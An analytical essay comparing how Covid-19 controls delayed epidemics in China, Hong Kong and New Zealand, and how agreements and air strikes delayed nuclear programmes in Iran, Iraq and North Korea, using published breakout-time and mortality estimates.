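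A few researchers estimate much lower totals. Ioannidis and colleagues projected 153,000 to 249,000 deaths in their main scenario, but 620,000 to 990,000 if everyone caught the virus, which is closer to what the surveillance data suggest. All these figures are well above the official count.

Whether the delay saved lives on balance depends on the same uncertain numbers. Huang, Li and Yin estimate that 1.48 million fewer people than expected died during the three years of control. Subtracting the deaths in the wave that followed leaves 767,000 lives saved. If Xiao and colleagues' central estimate is right, the wave killed more people than the controls had saved. Neither calculation shows what would have happened if the virus had spread through an unvaccinated China in 2020.

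### How far vaccination explains the outcomes

The death rates only partly support the explanation that New Zealand did well because it used the time to vaccinate the old, and that Hong Kong and mainland China did badly because they did not. Hong Kong had recorded more than 1,200 deaths per million people by late May 2022, while New Zealand's excess deaths over four years were about 550 per million. But independent estimates for mainland China range from 500 to 1,300 per million, so its death rate may have been as high as Hong Kong's, even though far more of its over-80s had completed a course of vaccination and they made up only about 2.5 per cent of the population, compared with more than 5 per cent in Hong Kong.

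By a rough calculation from Smith and colleagues' data, about 2,300 people would have died in Hong Kong by 21 March, instead of 5,906, if 95 per cent of over-60s had received two doses and the reported death rates for vaccinated and unvaccinated people had stayed the same. If daily mortality had fallen in proportion, it would have peaked at about 14 per million. New Zealand's peak was 2.1 per million when they made the comparison, and although daily mortality there rose somewhat higher later in the year, the gap remained wide.

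Even this probably exaggerates the effect of coverage. The reported rates appear to divide deaths by the number of people vaccinated at the end of the period, after many had rushed to get a dose during the wave. That number overstates the size of the vaccinated group for most of the wave, and so understates its death rate.

The type of vaccine accounts for some of the remaining gap. New Zealand mainly used Pfizer's mRNA vaccine. Hong Kong offered both the Pfizer vaccine and CoronaVac, a Chinese vaccine made from inactivated virus. Mainland China relied on its own inactivated vaccines and authorised foreign mRNA vaccines only for expatriates. Fung and colleagues cite an estimate that two doses of CoronaVac reduced the risk of death among over-80s by 55 per cent. Protection also fades, and only 2 per cent of Hong Kong's over-80s had received a booster when its wave began.

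The speed of the wave mattered most in mainland China. Li cites a projection that Shanghai would need more than 74,000 hospital beds and 3,700 intensive-care beds at the peak, far more than it had. Patients with heart disease or strokes had to wait for treatment, and they probably accounted for some of the excess deaths. A slower reopening would have spread the same infections over more weeks, as flattening the curve was meant to do in Britain.

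Differences between variants explain little of the contrast, since all three places had their large waves with Omicron. The delay spared New Zealand a nationwide wave of Delta, which was much more likely to kill. But Omicron was mild mainly for people who already had some immunity. *Epidemiology of Infections with SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2 Variant, Hong Kong, January–March 2022* found that unvaccinated patients had a broadly similar risk of death to patients in the city's earlier waves. Waiting for a milder variant would therefore have helped much less without vaccines. PHCC cites a model in which vaccination saved 6,650 lives in New Zealand between January 2022 and June 2023, more than the country's total Covid-19 deaths.

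### The return of other infections

Keeping people apart also stops other viruses, which later return. Influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in babies, almost disappeared from New Zealand in the winter of 2020. In April 2021 the government allowed travel from Australia without quarantine, and that winter RSV caused an unusually large epidemic that filled children's wards. Western Australia had a similar surge a few months earlier, in summer, when RSV is normally rare. Northern China had a wave of respiratory illness among children in the autumn of 2023, the first autumn after the Covid-19 controls ended.

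The usual explanation is that people who would have caught these infections in the missing season were still susceptible when the viruses returned. Mothers who had not been exposed to RSV recently may also have passed on fewer antibodies to their newborns, who are most likely to become severely ill.

A large RSV epidemic does not by itself mean more illness in total. If one winter has no cases and the next has twice the normal number, the total is the same as in two normal winters. Some children also benefit from the delay, because RSV is less dangerous at two years old than at two months. Part of the rise in recorded cases came from laboratories testing more patients than before the pandemic. But a hospital that can cope with a normal winter may not cope with twice as many cases, and children can then get worse care.

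New Zealand's death figures show no sign that the returning infections cancelled out the benefit. Plank and colleagues found that excess deaths closely followed reported Covid-19 deaths in timing and in the ages of those who died. Deaths are a poor measure of the harm RSV does to children, however, because in rich countries it puts many of them in hospital but kills very few.

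## Iran's breakout time from the 2015 agreement to the 2026 war

A state gets closer to a nuclear weapon only if its government decides to, whereas an epidemic spreads unless people stop it. Other governments can try to make the remaining steps take longer, so that they have time to respond. In Iran's case, they have measured this margin as breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Iran has long denied wanting a bomb. An agreement in 2015 raised its breakout time to about a year, but by 2025 it had fallen to less than a week. Air strikes have since lengthened it by an amount that nobody can check.

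### How analysts calculate breakout time

Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, while weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 per cent. Iran raises the share with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Analysts measure the effort of separation in separative work units. Breakout time is the number of units needed for one bomb divided by the number the centrifuges can deliver in a year.

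In March 2015, Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, calculated Iran's breakout time in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Enriching natural uranium to make enough material for one bomb takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work. Iran was running about 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges, its first model, each delivering up to one unit a year. Dividing 5,000 by 9,000 gives 0.56 years, or between six and seven months.

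Iran could have halved its breakout time by starting from its stock of uranium already enriched to 3.5 per cent. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Enrichment to 3.5 per cent reduces that number to about 28, and enrichment to 60 per cent reduces it to less than one, so the centrifuges do nearly all their work long before the uranium reaches weapons grade.

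*Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) estimates that enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 4,000 units of enrichment work starting from natural uranium, but only 96 starting from uranium at 60 per cent. These totals are lower than Heinonen's mainly because Lincy and Milhollin assume 20 kilograms of uranium per bomb and he assumes 27. In May 2025 Iran's two main plants could deliver about 130 units a day. In theory, they could enrich enough uranium for one bomb in less than a day and for five within a week. Lincy and Milhollin call these times minimums, since some centrifuges might perform badly or Iran might not use them all.

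### Why a bomb takes longer than its uranium

Breakout time ends when Iran has enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Iran would then have to turn the uranium from gas into metal, build the rest of the device and, for most military purposes, fit it to a missile. In July 2025 the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* estimated that these steps would take months for a crude device and a year or more for a missile warhead.

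Press reports often merge the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb with the time it would need to build the weapon, and officials do not always count to the same end point. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, before the strikes of June 2025 US intelligence thought Iran would need one to two weeks for the uranium and at least three months for a deliverable weapon. Israel's Mossad thought Iran could have a crude device in 15 days.

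Governments concentrate on uranium enrichment because the later work of building a weapon can take place in small workshops that are hard to find. A large enrichment plant is easier to watch, and inspectors can weigh the uranium it produces.

### What the 2015 agreement changed

Iran signed the agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return for relief from sanctions, it accepted limits on everything that determines its breakout time. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* lists these limits. For ten years Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all IR-1s, out of 6,104 installed. For 15 years it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and the agreement capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent. Other provisions blocked plutonium, the second route to a bomb, for at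 least 15 years.

Lincy and Milhollin assume that an IR-1 centrifuge delivers 0.8 separative work units a year. At that rate, 5,060 machines deliver about 4,050 units a year, so producing enough material for a bomb from natural uranium would take about a year. The cap on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium kept it from starting with much of that work already done.

Before the limits took effect, US Secretary of State John Kerry put Iran's breakout time at about two months. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* calculated 1.6 months for October 2015, and Heinonen estimated three months. The agreement does not mention a one-year breakout time, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), its limits meant a breakout time of at least a year at Iran's declared plants for at least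 ten years. The breakout time would then have shrunk as the limits expired, starting in January 2026.

A long breakout time is useful only if the breakout is detected early. Heinonen treats breakout time as the sum of detection time and the time left to act. If Iran broke the rules openly, he thought inspectors would know within about two weeks and the IAEA's board could respond one or two weeks later. If Iran hid the violation, he thought laboratory tests of samples would take at least two months and a second round another month, leaving governments only three or four months to act. Iran therefore also accepted closer monitoring, including of the plants that made its centrifuges, and gave inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites.

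### From a year to less than a week

US President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although Iran had been complying. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then broke them one at a time. According to Lincy and Milhollin, it first exceeded the limits on enrichment level and stockpile in July and August 2019. In January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuges. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard estimate that breakout time was 3.8 months by late February 2020.

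Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. In March 2022 a State Department official said Iran might need as little as one week to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the time at "probably less than one week".

According to Lincy and Milhollin's figures, by May 2025 Iran's centrifuges could do nearly 12 times as much work per year as the agreement had allowed, largely because newer models deliver five to eight times as much as an IR-1. But the work needed had fallen about fortyfold, from 4,000 units to 96, so Iran's stored uranium shortened breakout time more than the new centrifuges did.

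Returning to the agreement would have reversed only part of this. Iran could have shipped out or diluted its uranium, but its engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. The Congressional Research Service reports that State Department officials therefore expected a breakout time of less than a year even if Iran resumed all its obligations.

The short breakout time did not lead to a bomb. The Arms Control Association says Iran stayed within reach of one for more than a year before the strikes, and in March 2025 US intelligence still judged that Iran was not building one. Iran had stopped giving the IAEA data from its centrifuge plants in February 2021 and removed many of the agency's monitoring devices in June 2022, but inspectors still visited the enrichment plants almost daily.

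### Stuxnet and the strikes of June 2025

Others had tried to slow the programme by force well before the agreement. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of centrifuges at the Natanz plant while showing their operators normal readings. It probably wrecked about 1,000 of the machines, roughly a tenth of those installed. Iran replaced them within months and kept accumulating enriched uranium, so estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. By March 2012, the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, reported that Iran had tripled its production of uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent, with new centrifuges in a plant under a mountain at Fordow.

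On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and over 12 days it also killed at least 14 of Iran's nuclear scientists. Eight days after the bombing began, the United States dropped 12 of its largest conventional bombs on Fordow. It also struck Natanz and the Isfahan site, where Iran converted uranium and stored much of it. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

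Officials disagreed at once about how much time this had gained (Davenport 2025, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*). A leaked Defense Intelligence Agency report gave an estimate of "maybe a few months", the Pentagon later said one to two years, and Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said "many years". Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching again in a "matter of months".

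The estimates differ partly because some cover rebuilding the three sites, which would take years, while others cover making one bomb's worth of uranium from what Iran already has, which needs only a small plant. CSIS estimates that if Iran can use its whole stockpile, breakout would take roughly one to three months. Setting up a small group of advanced centrifuges might take six weeks, and enriching enough uranium for one bomb another five to ten days. If the strikes destroyed or buried the more highly enriched uranium, breakout would take at least 6 to 12 months.

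Both cases assume that Iran has thousands of centrifuges stored elsewhere. Nobody outside Iran knows, because inspectors lost sight of centrifuge production in 2021.

### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) records that Trump listed preventing an Iranian bomb among his aims, although he had said after the previous strikes that Iran's main enrichment facilities were "completely and totally obliterated". Days before the war, his envoy Steve Witkoff warned that Iran was about a week from having enough material for a bomb (The Washington Times, 2026). His figure matches estimates from before June 2025, when the enrichment plants were working, but the Arms Control Association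 judged that by February 2026 Iran would have needed longer.

Before June 2025, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need three to six months to enrich the uranium and build a weapon, according to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources. After the June strikes, they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year. In May 2026, after two months of a new war aimed mostly at conventional targets, the estimate had not changed.

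By this measure, the 2025 strikes gained about six months and the 2026 war gained none. But the estimate runs from the day Iran decides to build a weapon, so it does not shrink while Iran waits. If Iran had started in June 2025 and the estimate was right, it could have had a bomb by June 2026. Any delay beyond that date is due to Iran not having started or not having got far.

Some people think force achieved more than these figures indicate. According to Reuters (2026), US Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that strikes on air defences have left Iran less able to protect its sites if it rushes for a bomb. David Albright, a former inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, says the killing of leading scientists makes it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. He accepts that bombing cannot erase what Iran knows on paper, but argues that practical "know-how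 certainly can be destroyed". But James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, said in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) that Iran could probably build a bomb in less than a year, and perhaps "substantially less".

### Why 440 kilograms limits what strikes can gain

Before the bombing began in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Most of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan. The US military considered the tunnels too deep to destroy, so it hit their entrances instead. Ynet cites an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security that places 265 to 287 kilograms at Isfahan, possibly 80 at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. The uranium is in cylinders about the size of a scuba tank, so Iran could move it without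 heavy equipment if it can get into the tunnels.

As long as this uranium exists, bombing centrifuges gains little time. On Lincy and Milhollin's assumptions, a hundred of Iran's advanced IR-6 centrifuges deliver about 660 separative work units a year. They would need six years to produce enough material for one bomb from natural uranium, but less than eight weeks from uranium already enriched to 60 per cent. The Arms Control Association likewise estimates that about 100 advanced centrifuges could produce the material from the stockpile within weeks.

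Burying the stockpile delays Iran only until it digs the uranium out. In July 2026 The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran had gained ways to reach it, and US intelligence reportedly also believes there is a narrow way in. Satellite images up to August showed no attempt to retrieve the uranium and no new enrichment. But Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) relays a report that Iran has gathered centrifuges at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeper complex near Natanz, possibly just to keep them safe.

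Diluting the uranium would reverse its enrichment and multiply the work needed for a bomb. An initial memorandum between the United States and Iran in June 2026 called for Iran to at least dilute its stock in exchange for sanctions waivers, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The deal soon collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, the oil route that Iran has tried to close.

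### What the strikes cost in inspection

The IAEA stopped verification when the bombing began in June 2025 and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, according to the text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

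UN sanctions returned between the strikes and the 2026 war. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 agreement contained a "snapback" clause. If any party to the deal reported that Iran was seriously in breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. The clause was due to lapse in October 2025, and Britain, France and Germany invoked it at the end of August, after the strikes had stopped known enrichment.

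The restored resolutions require Iran to suspend enrichment altogether, which is stricter than the 2015 limits. But the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) notes that the IAEA cannot verify whether Iran has done so. Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are back in force. Snapback, which the three European governments could use only once, therefore raised the penalty for defying the UN without adding a measurable delay.

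Heinonen's formula shows why the loss of inspection matters. In early June 2025 breakout time was only days, but inspectors were at the plants almost every day and would probably have noticed a breakout while it was under way. Now Iran might need nine months to a year to make a weapon, but if nobody notices for the first eight months, governments would have only one to four months to act. The strikes lengthened the time Iran needs but made detection far less certain, so the warning time could be longer or shorter than before.

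Detection also relies on national intelligence services and satellites. Israel reportedly tracked the centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain, and the 2025 strikes showed how deeply its intelligence services had penetrated Iran. Satellites can show trucks and digging at a tunnel entrance, but not what centrifuges inside are producing. The IAEA has never inspected the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or condition.

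Inspectors have lost what they call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the uranium has been. Even if they returned tomorrow, they would have to rebuild the inventory from Iran's own statements and whatever they could recover from wrecked tunnels. The stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent is enough for about ten bombs, so an unexplained shortfall of a tenth could be enough for one.

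### The position in December 2026

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. When Grossi addressed the Council the following month, Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

The IAEA reported on 13 November that it could not locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency therefore lacked the evidence to rule out that Iran had diverted some of its nuclear material from peaceful use. This does not mean that Iran has diverted any. Inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that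 Grossi said in October he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed sites. A deputy foreign minister said in November that Iran would not admit inspectors to those sites until the war had ended for good.

Negotiations are deadlocked. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran refuses to send its uranium abroad under any deal. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that Trump said on 4 December that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government. He has also said that the US naval blockade makes a deal unnecessary. A blockade can reduce Iran's income, but it does not affect uranium already in the country.

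Iran may also want a bomb more than it did before. US intelligence reportedly believes that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, does not share his father's reluctance to build one, although much of the evidence predates the war. The Arms Control Association warned in July 2025 that the strikes might give Iran more reason to seek nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Historians debate whether Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor had the same effect on Iraq.

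### The case for the agreement and the case against it

The agreement kept breakout time at about a year from January 2016 until mid-2019, when Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits, a year after the United States left. It did so without a war and with more inspection than before. The Arms Control Association describes the aim as making breakout harder and less attractive, and the agreement's supporters never claimed that it made a bomb impossible.

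Critics doubted the one-year breakout estimate from the beginning. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argued that the figure was chosen to win over Congress. Heinonen calculated only seven to eight months, using the 6,500 centrifuges then under discussion. The lower final limit explains much of the difference, and the rest depends on how well an IR-1 centrifuge performs. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* defended an assumed output of one separative work unit a year per IR-1 as consistent with Iran's record. It also opposed demanding that Iran destroy its spare centrifuges, because Iran would then want factories to make replacements, and activity at those factories could hide secret work.

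A more serious objection is that the one-year breakout time applied only to declared plants. Lincy and Milhollin observe that no country has ever diverted material from inspected sites and raced to build a bomb, probably because other countries would detect it and might attack. A secret plant is the more likely route, and better centrifuges make one easier to hide. They estimate that 3,000 IR-6 machines could produce enough material for a bomb from natural uranium in two and a half months, in a space about the size of two ice-hockey rinks. The agreement addressed this risk by requiring inspection of the whole supply chain, from uranium to centrifuge parts. Those inspections could not guarantee detection, but they covered far more than anyone can inspect now.

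Critics also said that the limits would expire while Iran kept the industry and expertise to enrich quickly. They were right that the agreement only postponed the problem. If it had survived, breakout time would have started to shrink in January 2026, when the first enrichment limits were due to expire. Leaving the agreement brought a worse result nearly four years earlier. By March 2022 Iran was about a week from a bomb's worth of uranium, and it had a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the agreement would have forbidden until 2031.

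## Iraq after the 1981 air strike and North Korea after the 1994 freeze

Iran's nuclear programme is unfinished, so the time its opponents have gained is still uncertain, but two older attempts to delay a bomb are over. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad. In 1994 the United States persuaded North Korea to freeze its production of plutonium, which can be used in bombs instead of enriched uranium. Iraq never built a bomb, while North Korea tested one in 2006 and now has dozens. These outcomes are weak evidence that bombing works better than agreement, because Iraq's programme ended as a result of a war Iraq started nine years after the strike, and North Korea's plutonium production stopped for as long as the freeze lasted.

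### What Osirak could have supplied

Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that makes plutonium efficiently. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, it would have yielded enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold Iraq a research reactor that used ordinary water and had few neutrons to spare for making plutonium. To get any, Iraq would have had to put extra uranium in or around the core, wait for neutrons to turn some of it into plutonium, and extract the plutonium chemically.

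A bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, even with a sophisticated design. The CIA thought Osirak could make 1 kilogram a year, Iraqi scientists calculated 2, the French about 4 and the Israelis about 8. By these estimates, Iraq would have needed between eight months and five years to make enough for one bomb. *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Hamza, 1998) gives a higher Iraqi figure of 5 to 7 kilograms a year. Khidhir Hamza had written Iraq's original plan for getting plutonium, but other Iraqi insiders dispute his reliability. The Iraqi figure of 2 kilograms is not neutral either, because it comes from a government that denied ever wanting bomb material from the reactor.

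All these figures assume that nobody would have stopped Iraq. French technicians worked at the site every day, and IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks. Reiter estimates that making one bomb's worth would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. It would also have used more fuel than research did, and France could have refused to send more. Albright and Hamza report that Iraq planned to remove the extra uranium before each visit and had ways to defeat the cameras. But in 2003, Hamza conceded that cheating with that reactor was difficult.

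France had also delivered about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as fuel. The strike did not remove this uranium, and Iraq could try to make a bomb from it without running the reactor.

### What Israel destroyed and what Iraq built next

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in less than two minutes, shortly before it was due to start. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to USC Dornsife. It did not destroy a laboratory suitable for research on extracting plutonium or a plant that could make uranium targets for the reactor. Iraq later used both, along with an older Soviet-supplied reactor, to make some plutonium in secret.

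Drawing on Iraqi documents and interviews with scientists, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that before the 1981 raid, Iraq's nuclear programme had little political direction and no facilities suited to making a bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), she concludes that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist" but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route.

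Saddam Hussein released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist, from detention in September 1981 and told him to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's account, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq also stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had renounced nuclear weapons, so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins. Iraq did the secret work elsewhere, and its scale shocked inspectors when they found it in 1991.

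*Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that Jafar told inspectors Iraq could not have carried out its enrichment programme without the attack. Iraqi officials had an obvious interest in blaming Israel, and Saddam had wanted a bomb for years. He told aides so repeatedly from 1978, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. His war with Iran, which began in 1980, gave him another reason. But the reorganisation came within months of the raid. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021) describes a US intelligence assessment from August 1981 that had already warned that the attack might increase Iraq's interest in a bomb.

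### How close Iraq was in 1991

For several years the larger programme achieved little. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes scientists who promised Saddam a breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be, and who knew by 1987 that they would miss the deadline. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil then took over and bought equipment abroad, especially from Germany.

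Iraq's main enrichment method used large magnets to separate the two kinds of uranium atom. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its first magnet plant was at least a year behind schedule and could not have produced its first 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium before 1992. Iraq also had one working centrifuge and planned to build 1,000, enough to produce 10 kilograms a year. Jafar expected them to be ready in 1993 or 1994. Albright estimated that the two methods together would have given Iraq enough uranium for two bombs by 1995.

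After the invasion of Kuwait, Saddam ordered a crash programme to make a bomb within six months from reactor fuel that Iraq already held. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* estimates that the fuel was enough for one or two weapons. The programme was several months behind schedule when American and allied bombing stopped it in January 1991. Inspectors concluded that Iraq might have finished an explosive device by the middle or end of that year if it had solved the remaining technical problems, though a warhead small enough for its missiles would have taken much longer. Inspectors later dismantled what the bombing had missed, including enrichment plants that the US-led coalition had not known about.

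### Did the strike gain time?

Many politicians credit the raid with preventing Saddam from having a nuclear bomb in 1991. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's version of this argument the best. Tamsett argues that the loss of Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which its engineers could not master in time, and that Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 proves the raid worked.

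Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enrichment was the slower route. But losing the reactor delayed a bomb only if Iraq could have used it to make plutonium, and Reiter thinks the French would have noticed and cut off the fuel. He adds that Tamsett assumed the reactor could produce 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate. Iraqi scientists also had not finished designing the explosive parts of a bomb by 1991, and they would have needed those parts for either a plutonium or a uranium bomb. But serious work on the explosive began only in the mid-1980s, and a government that already had plutonium might have pushed the design work harder.

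A third possibility is that Iraq would have turned to secret enrichment even without the raid, once it found that it could not cheat at Osirak. Reiter accepts this but thinks it would have happened later. If he is right, the raid sped up Iraq's progress toward a bomb, even though it destroyed a reactor. Iraq still had no bomb by 1991, but that could be either because the raid delayed it by years or because the effort the raid prompted was unfinished.

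### What North Korea froze

North Korea had built its own small gas-graphite reactor at Yongbyon, the type France had refused to sell Iraq. It had run since 1986, and two much larger ones were under construction, one at Yongbyon and one at Taechon. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for five or six bombs. US intelligence already suspected that North Korea had separated enough plutonium for one or two more before 1992.

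The US government considered bombing Yongbyon. According to Reiter, General Gary Luck, who commanded US forces in South Korea, feared that a raid like Israel's would lead North Korea to invade the South. The United States and North Korea instead signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. It gave North Korea one month to freeze its graphite reactors and related facilities, including the plant that extracted plutonium, under IAEA monitoring (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Agreed Framework Text*, 2021). North Korea also agreed to store the spent fuel rods safely and not to extract their plutonium.

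In return, the United States agreed to arrange for two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* describes these reactors as less useful for making bombs. North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first one was ready. The United States also promised assurances against nuclear attack and steps towards normal relations. North Korea had to dismantle its own reactors only when the new ones were complete, so it could restart them until then.

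### The plutonium North Korea did not make

The freeze held for eight years, until December 2002. A graphite reactor makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for every megawatt of heat it produces over a day. The small reactor could produce 20 to 25 megawatts of heat. If it had run for 300 days a year, it would have made 5.4 to 6.8 kilograms of plutonium a year. Over eight years that is 43 to 54 kilograms, enough for nine to eleven bombs at 5 kilograms each. The reactor had run less steadily before 1994, and at that pace the total might have been closer to 30 kilograms. The rods in storage would have added enough plutonium for five or six more bombs.

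The two unfinished reactors matter far more. They were designed to produce about 200 and 800 megawatts of heat, so by the same rule they would have made 54 and 216 kilograms of plutonium a year. If the first had run from 1997 and the second from 1999, they would have made nearly 1.2 tonnes by the end of 2002, enough for more than 200 bombs. That is an upper limit, because North Korea was in famine and economic collapse in those years and might not have finished either reactor on time, or at all.

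Part of this delay outlasted the agreement. North Korea restarted the small reactor after 2002, but the two large, unfinished reactors had deteriorated, and it never completed them.

### The uranium dispute and the end of the deal

By 2002 the new reactors were years late, and builders had only just poured the first concrete. That summer, US intelligence concluded that North Korea was buying parts for a large centrifuge plant. In October the US envoy James Kelly confronted officials in Pyongyang. The Americans said the officials admitted to an enrichment programme, but North Korea denied this and said it had only claimed a right to nuclear weapons.

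The Agreed Framework's freeze covered graphite reactors and related facilities and did not mention enrichment. But the agreement also committed North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration in which it and South Korea had renounced enrichment plants. A secret enrichment plant would therefore have broken North Korea's commitments.

It is less clear how far the work had got by 2002. That autumn the CIA said the plant might produce enough uranium for two or more bombs a year by the middle of the decade, but in 2007 a US intelligence official expressed only moderate confidence that the programme still existed. In 2010 North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. His visit settled whether North Korea could enrich uranium, but it remained unclear how much the country had built before the deal collapsed.

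The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and restarted the small reactor. By its own account, it had extracted the plutonium from all 8,000 stored rods by the middle of that year. The freeze had kept this plutonium out of bombs for about nine years, and North Korea recovered it within months.

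It carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, with a yield of less than a kiloton. Five more followed by 2017.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that North Korea had about 60 assembled warheads in January 2026, up from 50 a year earlier, and enough material for up to 90. The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026) reports this estimate and a statement by South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, that North Korea makes enough material for 10 to 20 weapons a year. The small reactor makes enough for only about one of these, so most of the material is probably uranium. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* cites lower outside estimates of about 50 assembled warheads and reports that North Korea is probably building another enrichment plant. Jung (2025), in *North Korea may already possess 150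 nuclear warheads*, reports a think tank's much higher estimate.

### Judging a delay without knowing the alternative

The delay caused by a strike or a freeze is the time between when a country would otherwise have got a bomb and when it actually gets one. Historians know roughly the second date for North Korea and neither date for Iraq. They have to argue about the missing dates from evidence of what each government intended and what its engineers could do.

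The evidence is better for North Korea's plutonium than for Iraq's program. North Korea's small reactor had run for years and produced spent fuel rods, and inspectors watched both the reactor and the rods throughout the freeze. Estimating what the freeze prevented requires assuming only that North Korea would have carried on. Osirak had never run, so any estimate for Iraq also requires assuming that Saddam would have cheated, that the French would have missed it or let it pass, and that the bomb design would have been ready.

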